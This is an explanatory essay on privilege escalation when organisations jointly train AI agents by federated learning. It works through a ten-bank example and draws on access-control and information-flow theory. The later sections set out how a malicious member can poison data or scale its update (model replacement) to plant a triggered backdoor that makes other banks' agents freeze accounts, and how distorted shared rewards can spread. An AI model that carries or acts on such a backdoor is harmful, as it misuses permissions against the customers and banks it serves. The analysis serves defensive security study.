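# Privilege escalation in federated learning between organisations that train AI agents together

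## What does privilege escalation mean when organisations train agents together?

Federated learning lets several organisations train one machine learning model without pooling their data. Each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central service, which combines them into a new shared version. Hospitals, banks and laboratories use this method when law, contract or commercial secrecy prevents them from sharing their records.

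Researchers have recently begun to extend federated learning from models to agents. An agent is software in which a language model plans and acts through tools. It can, for example, query a database, ask a customer for a missing document or change the status of an account. It keeps a memory of earlier work and has permissions, which are the rights its owner has given it in other computer systems.

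In computer security, privilege escalation means gaining the ability to read, change or do more than one was authorised to. A customer who finds a way to see other customers' orders has escalated privileges, and so has an intruder who turns a guest login into an administrator's. No established field studies privilege escalation in federated learning under that name, so the relevant findings come from work on federated learning security, agent security and access control.

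*Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates joint learning with banks whose agents verify customers' identities. This section extends the example to show the security problem. Suppose ten banks run such agents. Each agent talks to applicants, reads their documents, looks them up in a registry, then passes the application, fails it or hands it to a human reviewer. Customer records may not leave the bank that holds them. The agents at Banks 1 to 7 can only read records, while those at Banks 8 to 10 can also freeze accounts. The banks want their agents to learn from one another, so they hire an outside company to run the exchange.

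### One round of training

The exchange happens in rounds. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Architecture for Multi-Tenant Agent Systems* (Kale, 2026) breaks a round into twelve steps, and Yang and colleagues describe what a member then does with the result. A round among the ten banks, with some steps merged, runs as follows.

1. The coordinator, the service that organises the training, opens a round and selects the members that will take part. The selected members form the round's cohort.
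2. Each selected bank checks that it is really dealing with the coordinator. It also reads the task configuration, which states what model the round trains, for what purpose and under which privacy rules. A bank whose own policy conflicts with the configuration stays out.
3. The coordinator sends the current shared model.
4. Each bank trains its copy on its own cases. The difference between the trained copy and the model it received is the bank's update.
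5. Each bank clips its update, which means shrinking it to an agreed maximum size, and adds random noise if the task calls for noise at this point.
6. Each bank sends its update to the aggregator, the service that combines updates. Cryptography can hide the individual updates from the aggregator.
7. The aggregator computes the combined update, and a privacy accountant adds the round to a running total of how much the training may have revealed.
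8. The coordinator decides whether the result may change the shared model, and a registry records the new version.
9. Each bank installs the new version and adapts it to its own tools and rules.

The combining in step 7 is usually a weighted average. Write G for the shared weights before the round (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and G′ for the shared weights after it:

G′ = G + Σₖ wₖ × updateₖ

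The sum runs over the banks in the cohort, and the factors wₖ add up to 1. In federated averaging, the standard method, wₖ is nₖ/n, where nₖ is the number of training cases at bank k and n is the total across the cohort. Some systems give every member the same factor instead.

If nine banks of equal size want to raise one weight in the shared model by 1 and a tenth wants to lower it by 2, the weight rises by (9 − 2)/10, or 0.7. Without the tenth bank, it would have risen by 1. One bank has therefore changed the model that all ten will run, as the method is designed to allow.

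The formula does not limit the size of an update. If the tenth bank had sent −19, the shared weight would have fallen by 1, against the wishes of the other nine. Clipping limits the size, but in Kale's sequence the member clips its own update, so the aggregator must either trust the member or find a way to check. The formula also has no term for permissions, so Bank 3's update is multiplied by the same factor in Bank 9's agent whether or not that agent can freeze accounts.

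Large language models have billions of weights, and organisations seldom exchange them all. They usually train an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a fixed model. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables, B and A. A full update to a 4,096 by 4,096 table contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter, with one table of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096, contains 65,536, about 0.4 per cent as many.

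Kale points out that averaging adapters can introduce an error, because the average of the products differs from the product of the averages. Suppose each table is a single number. If Bank 1 has B = 2 and A = 3, its update is 6; if Bank 2 has B = 4 and A = 1, its update is 4. The correct average is 5, but an aggregator that averages the Bs and the As separately gets 3 × 2 = 6. To avoid the error, the banks can all freeze the same table, or the aggregator can multiply before averaging. Kale also warns that a malicious participant can use an adapter, despite its small size, to poison the shared model (corrupt what it learns) or to try to alter its safety behaviour.

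### Permissions and the confused deputy

An agent's permissions are separate from its weights. When Bank 9's agent tries to freeze an account, it sends a request to the bank's account system, which checks whether the agent's login has the right to freeze accounts. Training cannot give Bank 4's agent this right, because Bank 4's account system would still refuse the request. But a shared update can change how Bank 9's agent uses a right it already has.

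Security engineers call a program in that position a confused deputy. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's users had access to a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept statistics about its own use in a system directory, where staff had given it permission to write files. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to replace the billing records with the debugging output.

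Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having both the user's rights and its own, with no way to specify which to use for each file. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program switch between the two, then found that some programs needed more than two sets of rights. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that each identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for one of the user's own files, and the compiler would write its output there without using its own licence.

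He observed that the compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong when somebody added a permission. The same can happen in shared learning. An agent that can only read records may learn to react firmly to any mismatch between two documents, and the worst result is a needless warning. If shared training passes that habit to an agent that can freeze accounts, customers lose access to their money.

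*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the modern version of Hardy's problem in symbols. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target resource for a user and (agent, target) is in R but (user, target) is not. In the paper's example, an employee asks for everyone's salary, and the agent answers using its own access to the personnel database, which the employee may not open.

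This definition assumes that a user gives the agent an order. In a federation, the party that caused an action may have last been involved weeks earlier. Suppose a clerk at Bank 9 who is entitled to freeze accounts asks for a routine identity check, and the agent freezes the account because Bank 3's update trained it to do so in such a case. The clerk and the agent both have the right to freeze accounts, so a test that compares their rights detects no escalation. The test works again if the definition replaces the user with the contributing member, because Bank 3 has no right to freeze accounts at Bank 9, but its update caused an agent with that right to use it.

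Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a different definition in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. They count as privilege escalation any agent action that exceeds the least privilege required for the user's intended task. Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the rights its work requires. By this definition, the freeze at Bank 9 is an escalation because an identity check does not require a freeze, and the bank can determine this without finding out who caused it. However, the definition also covers honest mistakes that exceed the task's needs, and someone has to establish what the task required. This definition is more practical for the bank's own monitoring, but determining whether another member has gained power also requires knowing where the behaviour came from.

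### What members share besides weights

How well an agent performs depends on more than its weights. Yang and colleagues divide an agent into five components, and each update has a separate block for each component, which may be empty. The policy chooses the next action. The memory holds lessons the agent can retrieve in similar cases. The tools are the functions it can call and their descriptions. The reward component evaluates whether a piece of work went well. Structured knowledge covers explicit procedures (skills), rules about the environment, and ontologies, which map one organisation's concepts to another's.

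| Component | An update the banks might share | Size reported for existing systems |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | an adapter trained on successful identity checks | 76.3 MB per round for a rank-8 adapter |
| Memory | a lesson: bring names into one spelling system before searching the registry | 33,000 tokens from all members together, condensed to 3,000 |
| Tools | an improved description of the registry search, with counts of calls and successes | 0.078 MB in one system, up to 20 MB per member and round in another |
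| Reward | a grading rule: the agent fails if it tells an applicant which field did not match | no figure |
| Structured knowledge | a four-step procedure for checking a business licence | 99 to 281 KB per family of tasks over a complete run |

The sizes are only roughly comparable because they come from different systems, some are per round and others per run, and the memory figure counts tokens (words or parts of words) while the others count bytes. The order can also change, since collections of text can grow large and researchers have compressed weight updates to a few kilobytes. An update's size is also a poor guide to its influence, because a twenty-word sentence in an agent's instructions can change how the agent behaves in every case it handles.

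Text cannot be averaged, so in systems that share lessons, a language model at the coordinator groups similar items, removes duplicates, then merges and ranks the rest. Yang and colleagues conclude that this makes the coordinator an agent in its own right. In an equal average across the ten banks, Bank 3's contribution counts for a tenth, which at least suggests a limit on its influence. Its written lesson has no fixed weight, and the coordinator's model may drop it or pass it on whole to all ten banks. Tool descriptions can have even more influence, as Yang and colleagues call a shared description "an instruction to every agent that reads it".

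A lesson's effect also depends on where the receiving bank puts it. Bank 9 may store Bank 3's remark about names in its agent's memory, where the agent consults it now and then. It may instead copy the remark into the agent's standing instructions, or use it as an example when training the component that judges the agent's work. This last use has the widest effect, because the bank later uses the component's judgments to improve the agent's policy, memory and skills. A member that distorts those judgments can therefore influence the agent without directly altering its actions.

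Yang and colleagues design such an exchange to produce agents that perform well while limiting leakage of private data and communication overhead. Keeping every agent within its permissions is not among their objectives, but they raise the issue in their open questions, noting that a capability may depend on permissions that another agent lacks and that a federation must withstand malicious contributions.

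### Who runs a federation

Kale's document describes how the work around the training is organised. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document in a series run by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Kale, of Cisco Systems, is the sole author. The draft is informational, not a standard, and it expires in January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. It is valuable because it carefully separates jobs that a single operator might otherwise do together.

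Kale names eight roles. The tenant participants are the members, which train on their own data. The coordinator creates training tasks, selects cohorts and distributes the model, while the aggregation service combines the updates. The privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over the training rounds, the model registry stores model versions, and the audit log records configurations, events and decisions. A policy authority sets the rules on who may take part, what data they may use and when a model may be released. An optional verifier examines evidence that participants and services run approved code.

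Each role has its own rights. A bank may submit an update for a round if the coordinator has invited it, but it may not choose the cohort or publish a model. One operator can fill several roles, and Kale notes that this changes the trust members must place in it. If the company that the ten banks hired acts as coordinator, aggregator and registry at once, it picks the members of each round, receives their updates and decides which version every bank installs. Cryptographic protection of the updates limits what the company can read but not which model it sends back, so the draft also describes signed records that let members check that a released model came from the round in question.

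The task configuration is the closest thing in the draft to a written grant of authority. Kale requires it to include the model, the permitted participants, the privacy budget, the clipping rule, the minimum cohort size and the criteria for release. Participants must be able to inspect it before contributing. None of the required fields covers the tools or permissions of the agents that will run the finished model, so the ten banks could fill in every field without recording that three of their agents can freeze accounts.

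### How far practice has come

Institutions already train models together. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a federation of Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, the three laboratories of the United States National Nuclear Security Administration. The laboratories first tested the system on openly available scientific papers, using versions of Meta's Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion weights. They then moved it to classified machines and trained models on proprietary data spread across the three sites. Only weights pass between the laboratories.

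A second project in the same account trained a model with 7 billion weights across four Department of Energy supercomputers. The participants divided a public set of chemistry tasks by subject, so each site had its own speciality. Over eight rounds, the shared model's test loss, a measure of prediction error, fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and it consistently did better than any site's own model. This was an experiment with public data, whereas the three weapons laboratories use their system for actual work. Kotevska and colleagues also mention mature deployments in finance and manufacturing, but name none. They add that nobody has yet validated how much information the shared weights leak at this scale and under realistic conditions.

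Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran trials of federated learning for fraud detection with 13 global banks, using ten million artificial transactions. In one trial, the banks trained a shared model to spot anomalous payments. According to Swift, it was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on a single institution's data. Because the transactions were artificial, the result shows that the technique can work but is weak evidence of how it would perform with real customers and criminals. Fintech News Singapore reported that Swift planned to bring in more participants before a second phase.

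Federations of agents are much less advanced. Yang and colleagues searched the literature up to 29 September 2026 and found established methods for jointly fine-tuning language models, along with several peer-reviewed studies that apply these methods to agents, such as agents that operate a phone's screen. For memory, tools, rules and skills, they found early methods, most of them preprints. For reward, they found no method that shares an evaluator of agents' work. The benefit of sharing is also sometimes in doubt. In one study they review, on shared knowledge about which tool to use, a simple retrieval baseline beat every variant that relied on a language model, and the researchers concluded that their benchmark could not measure the benefit of sharing.

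The ten-bank example is therefore a projection from two things that exist separately: federated training of models in production and agents with real permissions. Researchers have to test the combination in simulated federations or on single agents, so their results are only indirect evidence of what would happen among real banks.

### Influence, data and control of the platform

Privilege escalation among the ten banks can take three forms, which differ in what somebody gains.

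A malicious member may gain influence over another member's agent. Suppose Bank 3 prepares an update that makes the agents at Banks 8, 9 and 10 freeze the account of any applicant whose file contains a certain phrase. Bank 3 never has a login at these banks, but it can now freeze accounts there by placing the phrase in a file, using the permissions those banks gave their agents. Security researchers call hidden behaviour that is activated by a chosen trigger a backdoor. The same update does less at Banks 1 to 7, where the account systems refuse agents' requests to freeze accounts. It may still do damage there, because an agent that can read records can also be led to disclose them. How much a malicious member gains therefore depends on the permissions other members have given their agents, which it may not know.

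Privilege escalation can also give someone access to data. The banks agreed to share updates so that nobody outside a bank would see its customers' records. If the coordinator can use Bank 6's update to reconstruct the passport numbers in Bank 6's training cases, it has gained read access that no bank granted. An employee at Bank 1 might also gain access by questioning the shared agent until it repeats something it learned from Bank 8. Neither case requires an agent to take a forbidden action. The data leaks through the update or the trained model, so there is no request to the bank's database for a permission check to block.

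Control of the platform is the widest gain because it can provide both of the others at once, without any clever manipulation of the training. An intruder, a dishonest employee of the operating company or a member with a stolen administrator's password might take over the coordinator, the aggregator or the registry. Whoever controls the registry can replace the model that all ten banks are about to install. Control of the coordinator lets an attacker choose which banks share a cohort, and Kale describes how that alone can help to isolate one bank's contribution.

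One of the three forms can lead to another. An attacker who influences Bank 9's agent may also get the bank's data, by teaching the agent to put customer details into messages that leave the bank. Separate names are still useful because the forms need different remedies. A rule that limits the effect of outlying updates doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen a registry password, and encryption that hides Bank 6's update from the aggregator also hides a poisoned update from anyone who might have caught it.

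Kale's list of adversaries fits the division fairly well. The malicious participant and the group of colluding participants seek influence, the curious coordinator and the curious aggregation service seek data, and the attacker who compromises the registry seeks the platform. The list also includes an attacker from outside the banks who plants malicious content in the traces from which an agent learns. An applicant at Bank 2 could do this with a forged document. If Bank 2 trains on the case, the applicant's text may shape the agent at Bank 9, and Bank 2 would appear responsible even though it is also a victim.

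### Error and permitted influence

A jointly trained agent can cause harm without any privilege escalation. Bank 9's agent may freeze the wrong account because it misread a blurred passport. This harms a customer, but nobody gains a power they lacked. The same is true when Bank 2 shares advice in good faith on the spelling of names, and that advice suits its own customers but produces false mismatches among Bank 9's. Machine learning researchers call this negative transfer, and it can do as much harm as an attack.

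Influence alone is not escalation either. Every bank that joins wants its agent to change in response to what the others have learned, and has consented to that. The consent is limited in scope, and the purpose in the task configuration should state that scope. If the stated purpose is to read identity documents more accurately, the consent covers an update that improves how agents read licences but not one that changes when they freeze accounts, even if Bank 9's agent has the technical right to carry out each freeze. A vague purpose, such as "improve the agents", gives the banks no clear limit to cite.

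In disputed cases, measurement can show whether one member's updates caused an effect, but not whether the effect was authorised. Yang and colleagues define the contribution of member j to member k as the difference between the agent k obtains from the federation and the agent it would have obtained without j's updates. If Bank 9's agent freezes the account when trained with Bank 3's update but not when trained without it, the update caused the freeze. Making this comparison requires repeating the training without Bank 3. Yang and colleagues also use the difference to measure performance, not power, and an update can improve the performance of Bank 9's agent while giving Bank 3 a backdoor.

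Their proposed gate against negative transfer shows how far apart the two can lie. A receiving member adds shared items to its agent one at a time and keeps an item only if the measured gain on its own test cases exceeds twice an error bound,

e = √( ((m + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/η)) / (2n) )

where m is the number of items, n the number of test cases and η the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. Under the stated conditions, the member ends up no worse off on average than it would have been alone, with probability at least 1 − η. The gate is strict. With ten items, 1,000 test cases and η of 5 per cent, e comes to about 0.073, so each item has to raise performance by nearly 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even so, a skill that speeds up licence checks enough to pass could also freeze one account in ten thousand on a competitor's behalf. That would lower the average by at most 0.0001, far below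 anything the gate can register.

Intent makes some cases hard to classify. Suppose Bank 3 teaches the agent in good faith to respond firmly to repeated mismatches, and account freezes at Bank 9 double as a result. Bank 3 did not plan this and cannot choose whose account the agent freezes, so it has gained no ability and the case is negative transfer. Now suppose Bank 3 notices the effect and starts steering applicants' files to trigger freezes. The update and the agent have not changed, but Bank 3 is now using a right that Bank 9 never gave it.

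## Why can secure organisations become insecure by joining a federation?

Bank 3 could exploit Bank 9's rights even though both banks enforced their own access rules correctly. Computer scientists had already encountered this kind of failure when organisations began to connect their databases. In the early 1990s, Gong and Qian's *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation* examined when systems that are secure on their own remain secure after they are linked.

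The answer starts from two principles. Autonomy means that any access a system permits on its own must remain possible after it joins the federation. Security means that any access a system denies on its own must remain denied, including access through a chain of intermediate steps.

Gong and Qian illustrate the danger with a company merger. Alice supervises Bob at a research organisation and may read his files, but Bob may not read hers. A corporation buys the organisation and lets its vice president, Charles, read Alice's project papers. Charles's secretary, Diana, can already read his files. If somebody gives Bob access to Diana's filing cabinet, he can reach Alice's papers through Diana and Charles.

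### A loop through two banks

The same thing can happen with roles, which are named sets of rights. Suppose a manager at Bank 1 has all the rights of a clerk there, plus the right to approve payments. At Bank 2, an auditor has all the rights of an assistant, plus some others. The banks then connect their systems, and each grants the other's staff one role:

1. Bank 2 lets clerks from Bank 1 act as auditors at Bank 2.
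2. Bank 1 lets assistants from Bank 2 act as managers at Bank 1.

A clerk at Bank 1 can now act as an auditor at Bank 2. Auditors at Bank 2 also have the rights of an assistant, and assistants there may act as managers at Bank 1. The clerk can therefore approve payments at Bank 1, which Bank 1 had never allowed.

Either grant alone would have been harmless, because no chain would have left a bank and returned to it. Together they also harm Bank 2, because its assistants can act as managers at Bank 1, managers have the rights of clerks, and clerks can act as auditors at Bank 2. All four roles therefore end up with the same rights. Shafiq, Joshi and colleagues (2005) describe this pattern in merged role systems, where a cycle lets junior roles inherit the permissions of senior ones. Unlike a confused deputy attack, this requires no deception, because the clerk uses only rights that somebody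 deliberately granted.

### Finding and repairing a violation

A computer can find such loops quickly. Write Aᵢ for the accesses that bank i permits internally, F for the proposed links between banks and R for accesses that the banks explicitly forbid. The combined system is

B = (A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ ∪ F) − R

Let B⁺ be B together with every indirect access that its chains produce, and let Aᵢ⁺ be the same for bank i alone. The combination is secure if every access in B⁺ between two roles of the same bank i is already in Aᵢ⁺. Gong and Qian show that the work of checking this grows no faster than the cube of the number of roles.

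Repairing a violation is harder. Removing every link always restores security, but it also ends the cooperation. In the four-role example, removing either link is enough, so the banks have to choose which one they need more. A simple and fast method is to add the links one at a time and skip any that would cause a violation, but keeping one link may force it to skip two others.

Gong and Qian prove that finding the largest safe set of links is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They show that a fast method would also solve a known hard problem, which is to break all the loops in a network by removing as few arrows as possible. Unless every NP-complete problem has a fast method, no fast method can guarantee an answer within a fixed number of links of the best one. The result holds even for simple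 access rules, and richer rules can only make the problem harder. The difficulty arises in large systems, whereas banks with twelve proposed links could test all 4,096 combinations.

The layout of the links also matters. If every link connects a central system to one other system, the whole is secure exactly when each linked pair is secure, so a new member only has to check its own connection to the centre. This does not hold if the links form a ring. Suppose Bank 1's clerks may act as auditors at Bank 2, Bank 2's assistants as auditors at Bank 3, and Bank 3's assistants as managers at Bank 1. If auditors at Bank 3 also have the rights of assistants there, the clerk again becomes a manager. Checking the banks two at a time would not reveal this, because each pair has only one link.

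Federated learning usually has a central layout too, with the coordinator in the middle, but the theorem gives the ten banks little protection. The security principle covers only access between two points in the same system, whereas Bank 3's power over accounts at Bank 9 is access between systems. Gong and Qian permit new access of that kind unless somebody forbids it, so the banks would have to put it in R. Even then, R as the paper defines it blocks only direct access, so a route through the shared agent would stay open. Gong and Qian mention a stricter reading that also bans indirect access and keeps the check fast. A federation of agents would need this reading and a list of forbidden effects, which Kale's task configuration does not require.

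### Labels for a jointly trained model

In joint training, Bank 3's update carries information into the shared model and so to Bank 9, even though Bank 3 receives no role at Bank 9. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning pointed out that most access controls govern immediate access to an object but not the paths that information can take afterwards. She defined information as flowing from one class to another whenever information in the first class affects the value of information in the second.

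In Denning's model, every object has a security class, and a rule states which classes may receive information from which others. When a computation combines several inputs, its result belongs to the lowest class that may receive information from all of them. This class is the join of the input classes, written ⊕. For the combining formula in a training round, the rule gives

class(G′) = class(G) ⊕ class(update₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(updateₙ)

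The factors wₖ no longer appear, so a bank that supplies a thousandth of the training cases affects the label as much as a bank that supplies half.

Denning also counts information flows that involve no copying. If a program sets b to 0 whenever a is 0, anyone who then sees that b is not 0 learns that a is not 0 either. Similarly, if Bank 6 joined a training round only after discovering a fraud, its presence in the cohort would disclose the fraud, even if encryption hid its update.

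Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* reduces the classic confidentiality rules, from Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), to two. A program may read an object only if the program's label is at least as high as the object's, and it may write to an object only if the object's label is at least as high as the program's. The second rule stops a program that handles secrets from copying them into a public file. It applies to programs and not to people, because a program may contain functions hidden from its user. Since nobody can be sure what a program does with what it reads, Sandhu assumes that every possible flow of information occurs. This assumption suits training well, because nobody can predict which records will leave a recognisable trace in the weights.

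Labels can be sets as well as levels ranging from public to top secret. In Sandhu's example, a file that combines salary and medical information carries both labels, and only a program cleared for both may read it. If Bank 1's records carry the label {1}, Bank 2's carry {2} and so on, a model that all ten banks train carries {1, 2, …, 10}. No bank has clearance for the other nine banks' records, which is why they chose federated learning. Under strict labels, Bank 4 could therefore contribute to the model but not install it.

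Trustworthiness works in the opposite direction. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), in which Biba set out his integrity model for the United States Air Force, deals with improper changes to information. One of its examples is a database of transport routes that many people may read but few should be able to alter, because emergency planning depends on it. A confidentiality label cannot express both needs, so Biba gave each object a separate integrity level.

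One of his policies lowers a program's integrity level whenever the program reads something less trustworthy:

new level = min(program's level, object's level)

Suppose nine banks have level 3 and one has level 1. After reading all ten updates, the aggregator has the lowest level among them, level 1, and so does the model it produces. MITRE treats running a program's instructions as a form of reading, so Bank 9's agent also drops to level 1 when it runs the model. A program may change only objects at or below its own level, so if Bank 9's account records have level 3, its agent can no longer freeze accounts.

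That would defeat the backdoor described earlier, but it would also remove an agent's power to freeze accounts even if its lowest-rated contributor was honest. The report acknowledges that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", since a program can lose the right to change objects it needs for its own work merely by reading something. A program whose level has fallen can recover only by restarting, which for the shared model would mean retraining without the low-rated bank.

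### The cost of applying the rules strictly

Each training round can make the shared model more confidential and less trustworthy, but never the reverse. Both changes restrict where the model's information may flow. Sandhu shows that the confidentiality and integrity rules can be combined into one ordering of classes, with high confidentiality and low integrity at the top. Information may flow into the top class from any other class, but not out of it.

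One way to comply is to restrict what goes into the model. In *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023), each item has a label listing the users who may read it, and a group may read the item only if every member may. Adding members to a group therefore never increases the data it may read. A model that serves ten banks could use only public data and data that each bank is willing to show the other nine. The banks could pool that data directly and would not need federated learning.

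*Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) offers a more flexible approach. It divides the training data into security domains and aims to make each answer depend only on the domains that the user is allowed to access. This would help if Bank 4 had the right to learn from Banks 5 and 6 but not from Bank 7. If each bank is allowed to access only its own domain, it gets no more than it could have trained alone.

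Better design of the surrounding system also has limits. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents under conservative label rules, varying the number of agents, their types and how they were connected. Some designs reduced the loss of usefulness as labels accumulated, but none prevented it entirely. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification, an authorised lowering of labels. They did not simulate joint training, so their measurements do not carry over to the ten banks, but labels that can only rise create the same problem in both settings.

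Sandhu describes the usual form of declassification, in which secret information may not flow directly to a public file but may flow to a sanitising process, which may then write to that file. He treats this as an exception to the normal rules. In federated learning, clipping and noise do the sanitising, so the entire exchange depends on this exception. The members accept a limit on how much information flows instead of a ban on any flow. Differential privacy bounds how much one record or member can affect what the federation releases, and other limits restrict how much one member can change the model.

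Because of these limits, somebody has to decide how much information flow is acceptable, rather than simply whether to permit it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes labels that record how much information an output carries about a given input. It also requires that a policy authorise any relaxation of a label and that proof of origin not confer trust automatically. A signature showing that an update came from Bank 3 would therefore not justify raising the update's integrity level.

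### Where permissions and learned influence differ

Approving each connection separately does not make the whole federation secure, whether the connections carry access rights or learned influence. But while a computer can establish whether a chain of permissions exists, learned influence is harder to check. In joint training, every member can influence every agent that runs the result, so a diagram of possible influence would connect every pair of banks and be no use. The banks need to know how strong the influence is and in which cases it appears. Tests can estimate this, but they cannot rule out an effect in untested cases.

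An access right also passes along a chain without weakening, so the clerk in the four-role example becomes a full manager. A member's influence on the model may fade as other members' updates and later training change the weights, but it is harder to withdraw. When Bank 1 cancels a link, access through it ends at once, whereas Bank 3's earlier updates remain in the model after Bank 3 leaves.

Influence is also hard to trace. A file can have a list of who may read it, but a model's weights have no such list for each training record, because training adds the effects of many records to the same numbers. Labels are hard to track even when a trained model only reads the labelled text. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. Yang and colleagues' comparison of training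 with and without a member can measure that member's effect, but it cannot attach a label to each record.

The unauthorised freeze at Bank 9 involves both kinds of connection. Bank 3's update affects the agent's decision statistically, but an ordinary permission determines whether the agent's request to the account system succeeds. Bank 9 can list what its agent's login is permitted to do. The list shows the most that any outside influence could achieve through that login, even if Bank 9 doesn't understand the weights, but it doesn't show how likely the harm is.

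### No common basis of trust

Gong and Qian assume that an administrator responsible for the whole federation, or a committee from the member systems, chooses the links. Their check also requires every system's access lists. Competing banks may not want to show one another who can approve payments, so even the easy part of the problem needs openness that a federation may lack.

*Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the lack of a shared authority over agents that belong to different organisations. It argues that most protections for agents assume a single owner that sets the policy, keeps the logs and decides whom to trust. Without such an owner, agents cannot readily verify one another's identity, and nobody can trace an action back to its source because the logs are separate.

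Joint learning also makes a federation harder to secure because each organisation rewards its agents by its own standards. Ko and colleagues describe an attacker who distorts one organisation's rewards so that unsafe behaviour scores well. The other agents learn the distorted aim through shared fine-tuning, without any need to conspire, and no organisation sees enough of the process to notice.

Another of their examples resembles the four-role loop, but with answers instead of roles. A contractor asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in the research department, then asks its personnel agent who earns the most there. Each answer may seem harmless on its own, but together they reveal one person's salary. A filter that examines each conversation separately would miss the leak.

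Ko and colleagues call for a pause in large-scale deployment until developers have solved these problems. Their position paper has no experiments, so it shows that the attacks are conceivable but not how often they would succeed. They also consider agents that may have no prior relationship. The ten banks have a contract, a coordinator whose identity they can check and a written task configuration, so impersonation is a smaller worry for them. The arguments about logs and rewards apply more strongly to the banks, since the logs contain customers' data and each bank judges its agent on its own cases.

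The proposed remedies also have problems. To handle conflicting goals and distorted rewards, Ko and colleagues suggest a trusted system that arbitrates between the organisations, but the members would have to trust whoever runs it. To trace information, they suggest that each agent hide a signature in the text it writes, though they acknowledge that later rephrasing could destroy it. This risk arises in a federation that shares written lessons, because the coordinator's language model rephrases lessons every time it merges two into one.

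## Can one member change other members' agents through shared weights?

Bank 3's only right in the federation is to submit an update when the coordinator invites it. Bank 3 can use that right to freeze an account at Bank 9 only if four conditions hold. The update's effect must survive averaging with the other banks' updates. It must also survive later training, including Bank 9's own adaptation of the model. The trigger must reach Bank 9's agent, for instance in an applicant's file. And the agent must have permission to freeze accounts and be able to make the request.

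No access rule stops this chain, because every request comes from someone entitled to make it. Bank 3's power therefore depends on how reliably each step works. The most relevant experiments test the steps separately. Some put hidden behaviour into a jointly trained model that classifies images or produces text. Others put hidden tool calls into agents trained by a single party.

### Corrupting the data, the update or the result

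Bank 3 can run the agreed training program on cases it has doctored. An outsider can do much the same by giving forged documents to an honest bank. A member can also alter its update directly, because the federation sees only the numbers members send, not how they produced them. A malicious aggregator can change the combined model itself before anyone installs it.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, measured how much a member gains by altering its update. Their attacker controls a compromised member's data, training procedure and final weights, and can change tactics between rounds, but does not control the aggregator or the honest members. In one simulation, 80,000 participants trained a model to predict the next word in Reddit text, and the attacker tried to make the model suggest a chosen word. To reach 50 per cent accuracy on this backdoor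 task, the attacker needed 8 participants if it could manipulate updates and 400 if it could only poison data.

The gap is due to averaging. Poisoned data changes Bank 3's update only as much as ordinary training on that data would, and averaging then shrinks the change to a tenth. If Bank 3 can edit its update directly, it can enlarge the change before averaging to compensate.

### Model replacement among ten equal members

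Let X be the model that Bank 3 wants all ten banks to run, such as a copy of the shared model with a backdoor added. As before, G and G′ are the shared weights before and after the round. Write S for the sum of the nine honest updates, and suppose Bank 3 sends 10(X − G). If every bank has the same weight in the average, then

G′ = G + (S + 10(X − G))/10 = X + S/10

If the honest updates are close to zero, or cancel one another out, the average is equal or close to X. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the shared model and 0.53 in X. Bank 3 sends 0.30, which is ten times the difference. The new weight is 0.53 if the other banks each send 0, and 0.539 if they each send 0.01.

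Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced this attack and called it model replacement. In their general formula, the attacker multiplies the difference by n/η, where n is the number of participants and η controls how far each round moves the shared model. For ten equal banks and a full average, the factor is 10. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) gives a version for unequal members, in which the factor is one divided by the attacker's weight in the average. A bank with a quarter of the training cases multiplies by 4, and a bank with a hundredth multiplies by 100. The smallest members therefore have to send the most conspicuous updates, unless they overstate their number of cases and the aggregator accepts the figure.

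The derivation describes the attacker's best case. It assumes that training has nearly finished. Honest updates are usually large early in training, so S/10 would pull the result away from X. It also assumes that there is only one attacker. If two banks independently sent 10(X − G), the model would move twice the intended distance, so they would have to coordinate and each send half as much.

Most importantly, the formula works only if nothing limits the size of an update. Suppose the aggregator enforces a maximum equal to the whole distance from G to X. Bank 3 can then move the model only a tenth of the way in one round. It could cover the rest in nine more rounds, but the honest banks' training may pull the model back. Robust aggregation, which limits the effect of unusual updates, can also make the formula fail.

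The attacker also needs to have X, which can be difficult to get if the aim is to remove something from the shared model. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* considers an attacker who wants to remove a model's resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. Every shared model the attacker receives already has this resistance, so the paper examines how a few cooperating members could extract a less resistant model during training. A backdoor is easier to prepare, because Bank 3 can start from the current shared model and train the extra behaviour into its own copy.

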